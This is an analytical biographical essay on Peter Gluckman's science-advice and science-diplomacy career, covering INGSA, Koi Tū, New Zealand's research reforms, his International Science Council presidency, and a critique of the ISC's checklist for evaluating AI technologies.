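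The categories still overlap. New Zealand, for example, has both national and global reasons to support the Antarctic Treaty, because it claims territory in Antarctica. Gluckman and his co-authors accepted that any government must see some benefit to itself, direct or indirect, before it spends money. Their scheme makes a ministry state its main reason, which helps settle who should pay and who should be in charge. A European training course, S4D4C's *The Pragmatic Approach*, now teaches the scheme.

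Living on the Real World's *A new framework for science diplomacy* describes an August 2025 editorial in *Science* in which Vaughan Turekian and Gluckman traced a move from building trust between nations, to solving shared problems, to a "transactional" model of deals and quick returns. According to Scimex's *Science diplomacy needs to be more business-like, experts say*, they thought science diplomacy had to adapt to this model but warned that it could encourage nationalism and deprive fundamental research of support. The AAAS and the Royal Society had revised their framework in February 2025, and George Washington University's *Science Diplomacy in an Era of Disruption* (2026) describes the new version as more pragmatic about national interests. Gluckman (2026), in *Science diplomacy*, argued that pragmatic cooperation matters more as multilateral institutions weaken. That is probably right,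 but transactional diplomacy is worse for New Zealand, which has less to bargain with than a large country and more to gain from common rules.

### The Auckland conference of 2014

In 2013 the International Council for Science (ICSU), a forerunner of the International Science Council, asked Gluckman to consider a worldwide network of science advisers. He convened a committee that spent a year planning a conference. Kristiann Allen of Gluckman's office prepared the official account, *Synthesis Report Science Advice to Governments Conference* (Allen, 2014), under his guidance.

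About 200 people from more than 40 countries met in Auckland on 28 and 29 August 2014, according to the closing statement published by the International Science Council. The speakers included the chief advisers of Britain, India, Malaysia and Australia, heads of national academies, and scholars such as Pielke, whose idea of the honest broker Gluckman had adopted. Anne Glover, who advised the president of the European Commission, complained that there was no point in having a chief science adviser and not using one, and the Commission's next president abolished her post a few months later.

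Delegates sketched a national system with expert committees and academies for slow, complicated questions, an individual adviser for quick and informal ones, and arrangements made in advance for emergencies. They did not try to choose the best national system. They thought an adviser's informal conversations with ministers and officials were often the most valuable part of the job. Delegates also amended the idea of the knowledge broker. They accepted that values affect which questions scientists ask and how they frame them, so they thought a broker should disclose those biases and then stay out of the wider political argument. Disclosing bias is more achievable than neutrality, which one official in Gluckman's 2012 survey had thought impossible.

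The meeting agreed to form a "semi-formal" network with a website and a conference every two years, and Gluckman was to lead its development. Many delegates also wanted a global set of principles for science advice, but they put this off because time was short and too many countries were missing. Gluckman borrowed a line from his Australian counterpart, Ian Chubb, and called science advice a contact sport "played with a straight bat".

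Allen's report acknowledges as a weakness that few of the conference's delegates were officials who receive advice. Most came from the scientific side, partly because ICSU was holding its general assembly in Auckland straight afterwards. Delegates therefore learned a good deal about how to give advice but much less about what makes a government ask for it.

### What INGSA does

The network became the International Network for Government Science Advice (INGSA). Gluckman chaired it until 2021, when Rémi Quirion, the chief scientist of Quebec and one of the Auckland speakers, took over.

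INGSA runs workshops, publishes case studies for training and gives small grants, mostly through regional chapters. Its African chapter pairs less experienced people with mentors and recruited a fourth group for 2025–26, according to INGSA's *News & Events*. In Asia, INGSA and the International Science Council offer grants of up to 10,000 Australian dollars for local projects. One in Malaysia taught food vendors how to use less disposable plastic, and another in Islamabad brought more than 80 people together to discuss waste. INGSA and Canada's International Development Research Centre also funded research projects in poorer countries in 2018, 2019 and 2021. INGSA (2024) announced plans for a training centre with the University of Rwanda.

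The Office of the Prime Minister's Chief Science Advisor reported in 2018 that INGSA had more than 5,000 members in over 80 countries, the latest count available. Anyone can join by signing up for the newsletter, so the number reflects interest more than activity. The network has grown since then and now has chapters for Europe and North America, a division for French speakers and a founding group in the Middle East. It also hosts the foreign ministry advisers' network, which began with four countries in 2016. When those advisers met their European Union counterparts in Copenhagen in December 2025, people from more than 30 countries took part.

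INGSA began its most ambitious research in February 2020. It wanted to know what evidence lay behind the restrictions governments imposed to control COVID-19, while many other groups were recording which restrictions were imposed. INGSA's *Preliminary findings from an exploratory study of the database* explains that more than 100 volunteers used an online form to log how their own countries had reached important decisions. By December 2020 this tracker covered over 100 countries, according to the Worldwide Universities Network's *Policies for pandemic response* (2020).

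The researchers set out to compare how governments used evidence, not to judge which policies worked. Volunteers could record published advice and public statements fairly easily, but most would have had no access to the private conversations that the Auckland delegates had rated highly. A government could therefore appear to ignore scientists whom its ministers regularly consulted in private. INGSA has since archived the tracker and says that longer-running projects, such as the one at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, took up the work.

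It is much harder to establish whether any of this changes how governments use advice. INGSA's *Effective science advice to governments in the developing world*, the final report on a project for low- and middle-income countries, lists milestones, outputs and development outcomes, but it is INGSA's account of its own work, and independent evaluations are hard to find. A convincing evaluation would follow ministries before and after their staff took part, and compare them with similar ministries that had no training. Without one, the evidence supports only the claim that INGSA has given advisers in many countries some training and colleagues to consult. That could help a lot in a job that often has only one holder per country.

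### Koi Tū and social cohesion

When Gluckman left the adviser's office in 2018, he planned to help set up a centre for science in policy, diplomacy and society at the University of Auckland. In March 2020 he became director of Koi Tū: The Centre for Informed Futures, a think tank the university launched under that name as a research centre in its Faculty of Arts. Koi Tū works on long-term problems that cut across ministries, the kind that officials were neglecting, according to his 2012 survey. Donations provide much of its funding.

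Koi Tū's best-known subject is social cohesion. The Asia New Zealand Foundation's *Sir Peter Gluckman* lists it among his main current interests, and he also advises a University of Oxford centre that studies it. Koi Tū began publishing on social cohesion in the first months of the pandemic, in papers that Gluckman wrote with the sociologist Paul Spoonley and others. They argue that a democracy can tolerate much disagreement as long as people trust public institutions and one another, and that inequality, rapid technological change and false information on social media weaken both kinds of trust. In their view, a country that has lost this trust will struggle to act on a pandemic or climate change, however good its scientific advice, because too few people will accept its decisions.

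Koi Tū therefore wants governments to protect cohesion deliberately and to involve communities before ministers decide. It tried one way of involving them in 2022, when it ran a citizens' assembly with Watercare, Auckland's water company. Residents heard from experts and discussed where the city should get more water. They recommended purified recycled wastewater, an option many politicians would be nervous about proposing.

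One assembly on water can't show that the method would restore trust across a country, and most people never take part in an assembly. Trust also isn't always a good goal, because people are sometimes right to distrust an institution, as the British were over mad cow disease. The strongest part of the argument is that governments are responsible for being open.

Two awards from these years reflect how broad Gluckman's work had become. In 2016 he received New Zealand's Blake Medal for leadership from BLAKE, a trust that credited him with bringing scientific advice to policymakers at home and overseas. In 2021 Singapore gave him its President's Science and Technology Medal. The University of Auckland's *Sir Peter Gluckman awarded Singapore’s highest science honour* (2021) notes that he persuaded food companies to run research and clinical trials in Singapore.

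### The reviews of science and universities

At the Auckland conference, Gluckman had distinguished scientific advice on public policy from advice on how to run and fund science. In 2024 the National-led government appointed him to give the second kind, as chair of the Science System Advisory Group, which reviewed public research, and of a parallel group on universities.

The science group thought the system was too fragmented, with many small organisations competing for limited money. The government published the group's first report in January 2025 and adopted two of its main ideas: fewer research institutes and a council to advise the prime minister. In July, seven state-owned Crown research institutes became three public research organisations, covering the bioeconomy, earth sciences, and public health and forensic science. ESR, which had reviewed the methamphetamine limit, became the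 one for public health and forensic science. Ministers also planned a fourth organisation, for advanced technology, and decided to close Callaghan Innovation, the state's innovation agency.

The group argued that New Zealand invested too little in research, but ministers announced the reforms without new funding. In December 2024, before the report came out, they had stopped the Marsden Fund, the main source of grants for curiosity-driven research, from supporting the humanities and social sciences, and told it to direct about half its money to work with potential economic benefits. Many researchers protested. The decision is at odds with Gluckman's own record, since the Auckland delegates had called the social sciences indispensable to good advice, and Koi Tū's work on cohesion depends on them.

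The new council, set up in May 2025, advises on priorities for research funding, including which fields offer too little economic benefit to justify investment. Shane Reti, then the science minister, chaired it, and Gluckman welcomed his own appointment to it in Koi Tū's *Sir Peter Gluckman welcomes new Chief Science Advisor*. Critics pointed out that its members leaned towards agricultural science and included no expert in mātauranga Māori, the knowledge tradition of New Zealand's indigenous people.

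Having a minister as chair is easier to defend in this body than in one that judges evidence on, say, drug residue or youth crime, where it would be a serious fault. Elected politicians are entitled to decide how much public money goes to research and for what broad purposes. The harder problem is that politicians and a handful of advisers are poor at predicting which fields will prove valuable. Gluckman also now sits on this body, which his own review proposed, so he has a reason to defend it.

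Scientists were still unhappy in 2026. *President's Column*, which Baisden (2024) wrote with Lucy Stewart, described "twin crises" in the universities and the wider research system. The *New Zealand Science Review* published it in August 2026, in an issue dated 2024. They wrote that nobody disputed the causes, but that getting the government to act on solutions was still very difficult. Ministers had reorganised seven institutes within about 18 months of asking for advice, which is quick for a reform of that size, but a merger mostly changes who manages scientists and does not fund more research.

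## President of the International Science Council and author on AI, 2018–2026

The non-governmental International Science Council (ISC) was also created by a merger, when the International Council for Science, which represented the natural sciences, joined with the International Social Science Council in 2018. It had more than 200 member organisations when Gluckman became president (International Science Council, 2021) and 266 when he left (Linthorst, 2026, *Robbert Dijkgraaf is het nieuwe gezicht van de internationale wetenschap*).

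The ISC has no power over governments and depends on members' dues and outside grants. Its main asset is access to scientists in nearly every country and field. It nominates experts to bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, advises UN agencies, sponsors international research programmes and defends scientists' freedom to work. The presidency is part-time, so Gluckman could run Koi Tū and chair the New Zealand reviews while he held it. The ISC's *Call for nominations to the ISC Governing Board* (2024) puts the workload at 10 to 14 hours a week, including a lot of travel.

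### Election, extension and succession

The ISC's members chose Gluckman as president-elect at their first assembly in July 2018, just after he left the adviser's office. He took over from the South African mathematician Daya Reddy in October 2021 and served for five years. Many biographies date his presidency to 2021–2024 because the ISC had announced a three-year mandate.

The extra time came from a reform of the ISC's statutes. Under the old rules, an election could replace the whole board except the president-elect, and the ISC's *ISC Extraordinary General Assembly* (2024) estimated that a new board took about a year to become fully operational. The reform lengthened terms from three years to four and staggered them, so half the board would leave every two years. To start the cycle, the ISC could either elect an entirely new board in January 2025 or keep the president and half the other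 members until October 2026. Most members preferred the second option, according to the ISC's *Proposal for transition to staggered ISC Governing Board terms of office* (2023).

Gluckman presented the plan to the members himself on 28 February 2024, although it extended his own term. The International Science Council's *Results of the vote* (2024) gives 90.6% of the weighted votes in favour, with 124 of the 147 eligible members taking part.

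In October 2021 the ISC's members elected the Japanese mathematician Motoko Kotani to succeed Gluckman in 2024, according to UArctic's *New Governing Board elected to provide scientific and strategic leadership* (2021). By December 2023 the ISC had no president-elect. The reason is unclear, as its proposal for the new terms mentions the vacancy but doesn't explain it. Kotani stayed on the board as a vice-president.

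Gluckman was still president when he opened the next assembly in Muscat, Oman, in January 2025, where the Dutch physicist and former education minister Robbert Dijkgraaf became president-elect. In June 2026, the International Science Council's *NEC report* (2026) listed Dijkgraaf as president, but the list was of people who would stay on the board after the October changeover. Gluckman visited Tokyo as president that July, according to the Science Council of Japan's *Meeting with President of the International Science Council (July 13, 2026)* (2026). Dijkgraaf took over on 23 October 2026, the last day of an ISC meeting in Beijing.

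The reform also gave a nominations committee control over who can stand for the board. The committee puts forward only one candidate for president-elect, so members can do little more than confirm its choice. In September 2025, Carsetti, Cueto and other members' representatives asked for a change to the election rules before the next vote, warning of lower participation and a weaker sense of ownership (*Letter to ISC President and Governing Board*, 2025).

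### Work with the UN and across political divides

At the ISC, Gluckman tried to bring scientists closer to the UN, much as he had tried to bring them closer to ministers when he was an adviser in New Zealand. By January 2025 the council had signed agreements with the World Health Organization, the Food and Agriculture Organization, the UN Environment Programme and the UN University, according to the International Science Council's *2025 General Assembly Draft Minutes* (2025). It had kept a full-time presence in New York since 2023, had worked with the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisory board since 2024, and had received requests for advice on the plastic pollution treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention.

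All this is good evidence that the ISC has access to the UN. It is much harder to trace whether its advice has changed any UN decisions. Some members in Muscat worried that the ISC could become an invisible adviser to the UN.

They also criticised Gluckman's draft strategy for 2025–2028. One called it too ambitious and complained that the ISC ran many small activities and kept adding new ones. Another warned that "to be prepared everywhere is to be weak everywhere". One suggestion was to concentrate on a single theme, such as AI, for three to five years. Gluckman had told them that the ISC should take on only work for which it had a unique role and enough capacity. After the discussion, he promised a plan for what the ISC would do over the next two years.

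Throughout his term the ISC had members on both sides of several conflicts. Dijkgraaf told Linthorst just after the handover that its members included the academies of Russia and Ukraine, Israel and Palestine, and North and South Korea. As a Dutch minister in 2022, Dijkgraaf had asked universities to stop working with Russia, which he called a political decision for a democratic government to make. He argued that the ISC, however, is an association of scientists and would soon be very small if it expelled countries. He cited a North Korean volcano that could erupt at any time, which British and French researchers have been able to study. Gluckman made a similar argument when he opened the Beijing meeting. He told delegates that science is a common language and should cross political and cultural divides, according to *以科学为舟赴美好未来* (代, 2026), a report in a Chinese science newspaper.

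The argument is strongest for dangers that many countries share, such as volcanic eruptions and pandemics. It is weaker when a government controls its national academy, because membership then also gives that government some standing.

In April 2026 the ISC took over from the European Commission as secretariat of the Multilateral Dialogue, a series of international talks on the principles and values of research cooperation. The Brussels Times' *EU transfers secretariat for global science talks to independent council* reports a grant of €1.2 million over three years. An independent host may make the talks look less like a European project, although the Commission still pays for them. The ISC's dependence on outside funding had already caused trouble in Muscat, where members heard that a planned mentoring scheme for displaced scientists might not go ahead because of changes in American science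 funding.

### The gap between principles and practice

Gluckman's main work on AI began in about late 2022, when leading scientists asked him whether the ISC would become an independent assessor of fast-moving AI technologies. In *Speech at the launch of international technology framework*, he recalled that the idea was "superficially appealing" but that discussions in New York, Geneva, Paris and Brussels convinced him it was impractical. He was probably right, because a small secretariat with no right to inspect a company's systems would have struggled to assess them.

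The same discussions persuaded him that the debate had skipped a step, because governments need to work out what a particular use of AI could do, and to whom, before they can decide what to regulate. UNESCO, the OECD and others had published principles for AI, such as fairness and respect for privacy, but a health ministry can agree with all of them and still not know what to check before it buys a diagnostic system. Some governments had meanwhile moved on to regulation. "What would you regulate and why?" Gluckman asked. He thought regulation at a general level was almost meaningless for a technology that changes so fast.

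Gluckman wrote *A framework for evaluating rapidly developing digital and related technologies* with Hema Sridhar, a former chief science adviser at New Zealand's defence ministry who worked with him at Koi Tū. The International Science Council (ISC) published it in October 2023, a week before the British government's AI Safety Summit. Gluckman and Sridhar revised it after comments from academics and officials, and the ISC released the new version in April 2024 as *A guide for policy-makers*. New Zealand's ambassador to France hosted the launch. Gluckman credited Sridhar with leading the writing.

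### What is on the checklist

The core of both papers is a long table of things to consider, with one or more questions for each. The 2024 table has roughly 70 entries. Gluckman and Sridhar drew on the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems and on a 2018 INGSA report on digital technology and wellbeing by Gluckman and Kristiann Allen.

The table starts with questions about individuals, covering whether users understand the system, whether they can opt out or challenge its output, and what it could do to their rights, privacy, jobs and mental health. Questions about society and civic life follow, on subjects such as education, journalism, political division and accountability for harm caused by algorithms. The economic entries include effects on essential services and on inequality in access to technology, and the geopolitical ones include surveillance and competition between states. The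 two environmental entries cover energy use and energy sources. The rest of the table is technical and covers the data, the model and the tasks it performs. Anyone applying the table to another technology, such as synthetic biology, would have to rewrite that part.

The list is meant for governments, regulators, trade negotiators, companies and civil society groups to go through when they consider a technology or, more often, a specific application for development and release. A government could also use it to write a national AI strategy or find gaps in its laws, and a company could use it for the impact assessments that the EU's AI Act requires. In Koi Tū's *Call for framework to evaluate new AI tech*, Sridhar suggested recording an assessment and returning to it after a year or two to see which risks had appeared.

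The 2024 version added entries on military use of civilian technology, Indigenous knowledge, the integrity of science and the "AI divide" between those with and without access. It also listed more ways to use the table, such as scanning for future risks. The first paper had a separate question about whether a technology would widen economic, social, educational or geographical inequality, while the 2024 version has only a narrower one about digital inequality. The first paper also included a plan for a diverse expert working group to develop the framework further, which the 2024 version does not mention.

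The guide has no worked example, so this one is hypothetical. Suppose a health ministry is considering an AI agent that reads family doctors' referral letters, ranks patients by urgency and books their hospital appointments. Under the guide's questions about individuals, officials would ask whether staff know when the ranking is unreliable, whether a patient can contest it, and what happens to the booking clerks if the agent works. Under its questions about data, they would examine the records used for training, because if hospitals used to see articulate patients from nearby suburbs first, the agent could learn to do the same.

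Under the economic heading, officials would consider what happens to appointments if the system fails. They would have to decide who is responsible when an urgent patient is wrongly placed at the bottom of the list. They would also need to know who controls the patients' data if a foreign company runs the model. The technical questions cover whether the model changes with use, how much it does without approval, and whether a doctor can overrule it.

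A ministry that did all this would probably find problems that a test of accuracy alone would miss. If a trial cut the average wait by a fifth but made rural patients wait longer, the checklist would help officials notice both effects, but not help them decide whether to go ahead.

### How useful the checklist is

Gluckman compared the guide to a pilot's checklist, which pilots must complete even when they expect no problem. This is a good argument for making the guide broad. Officials buying software for a hospital may never think about energy supply or the loss of clinical skills, and they can dismiss an irrelevant question in a few seconds.

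Unlike a pilot's checklist, Gluckman and Sridhar's guide sets no thresholds for acceptable answers. A pilot who finds too little fuel or another serious fault does not take off, but a developer could answer every question in the guide, find serious risks and release the product anyway without breaking a rule. The guide also says that no single consideration should have priority, so the format of a dataset has the same standing as possible military use.

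Some of this was deliberate. Gluckman and Sridhar described the guide as a complement to regulation, to be adapted to each context, and Gluckman said at the launch that it was neither dogmatic nor definitive. The restraint also fits his view that advisers explain the options and politicians choose. But an adviser who leaves the choice to politicians can still say which risks are large and which are trivial, as Gluckman had done when he recommended a specific figure for methamphetamine residue. ISC members later complained that his strategy covered everything and ranked little, and the same complaint applies to the checklist.

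Reviewers suggested adding case studies to test the framework. Gluckman and Sridhar replied that case studies would take a lot of work, could narrow how people saw the framework, and were best left to policymakers working with local experts. The concern about narrowing is fair, but even two contrasting cases would have shown whether different officials reach similar conclusions from the same questions.

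The guide reports strong support from experts and officials. Those acknowledged for feedback include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the astronomer Martin Rees and the statistician David Spiegelhalter. Their interest suggests that the gap was real, but it is weak evidence that the checklist is being used. A published assessment by a ministry or company that had used it would be better evidence, especially if the assessment had changed a decision.

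The guide also predates the widespread use of AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves using software, accounts and websites. Its questions about autonomy, combined tasks and human oversight suit agents well, probably better than they suited the chatbots of 2024. But it omits questions officials would need to ask about which systems an agent can enter, whether staff can stop it halfway and undo what it has done, and how it behaves when a restriction blocks its task. The 2023 paper included a question about methods for dealing with "unforeseen emergent properties", but the 2024 version dropped those words. A review after a year or two is also too slow if the supplier replaces the underlying model every few months.

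The table's largest omission is a direct question about loss of human control or mass casualties, even though both papers accept that some harmful consequences of AI could be "existential in magnitude" and favour a relatively precautionary approach. Such catastrophic risks come mostly from what a powerful model can do, whoever uses it, so a method that works best on one application at a time is poorly suited to them.

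### Public statements on AI

Gluckman's best-documented statements on AI date from the release of the two papers. In October 2023 he said that the debate had to get beyond claims that AI would create a nirvana or destroy the world. He argued that all technologies get used for both good and bad purposes, and that the task is to make the good uses more likely. He added that a harmful use of technology used to mean a bomb or a weapon, but now also meant damage to society and mental health. When he repeated the point in 2024 for Koi Tū's *NZ researchers drive work on international AI framework*, he included damage to democracy. ITP's *NZ researchers propose framework to bridge gap between AI principles and governance* pointed out that he and Sridhar were not proposing regulation specific to AI.

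Two news headlines present Gluckman's views on AI more dramatically. Koi Tū's *Artificial intelligence* links to an article in the New Zealand news outlet Stuff whose headline has him saying that the world is at a "tipping point". Dunkley's *AI 'as dangerous as a nuclear bomb', says Peter Gluckman*, published by the business news site BusinessDesk during his presidency, begins with the much narrower question of whether news publishers can make AI companies pay for their content. Gluckman thought publishers would have to be "very specific" about how chatbots had used their stories. According to a photo caption, he thought AI raised issues of democracy and national security but also offered opportunities.

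The nuclear comparison fits the checklist better if he was describing how much damage AI could do to a society, as he had since 2023. On that reading, he was worried about AI but did not think a single rule could cover all its uses. A literal comparison is hard to reconcile with the checklist, because governments control nuclear material with treaties, inspections and criminal law, and a voluntary list of questions would not be enough.

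When Gluckman's presidency ended, responsible AI was one of three themes at the Beijing meeting, according to 高 and 金 (2026) in *2026国际科学理事会中期会员大会暨北京科学对话在京开幕*. In his opening address, he regretted that global enthusiasm for the Paris climate agreement and the UN's development goals had faded since their launch. He also warned that basic science, the social sciences and the humanities were losing resources, as they had in New Zealand under the government he was advising. The meeting produced a Beijing Science Declaration, which calls for responsible AI to help meet global challenges. At the Paris launch two years earlier, Gluckman had said that high-level principles for AI were relatively easy to write and had little practical effect.
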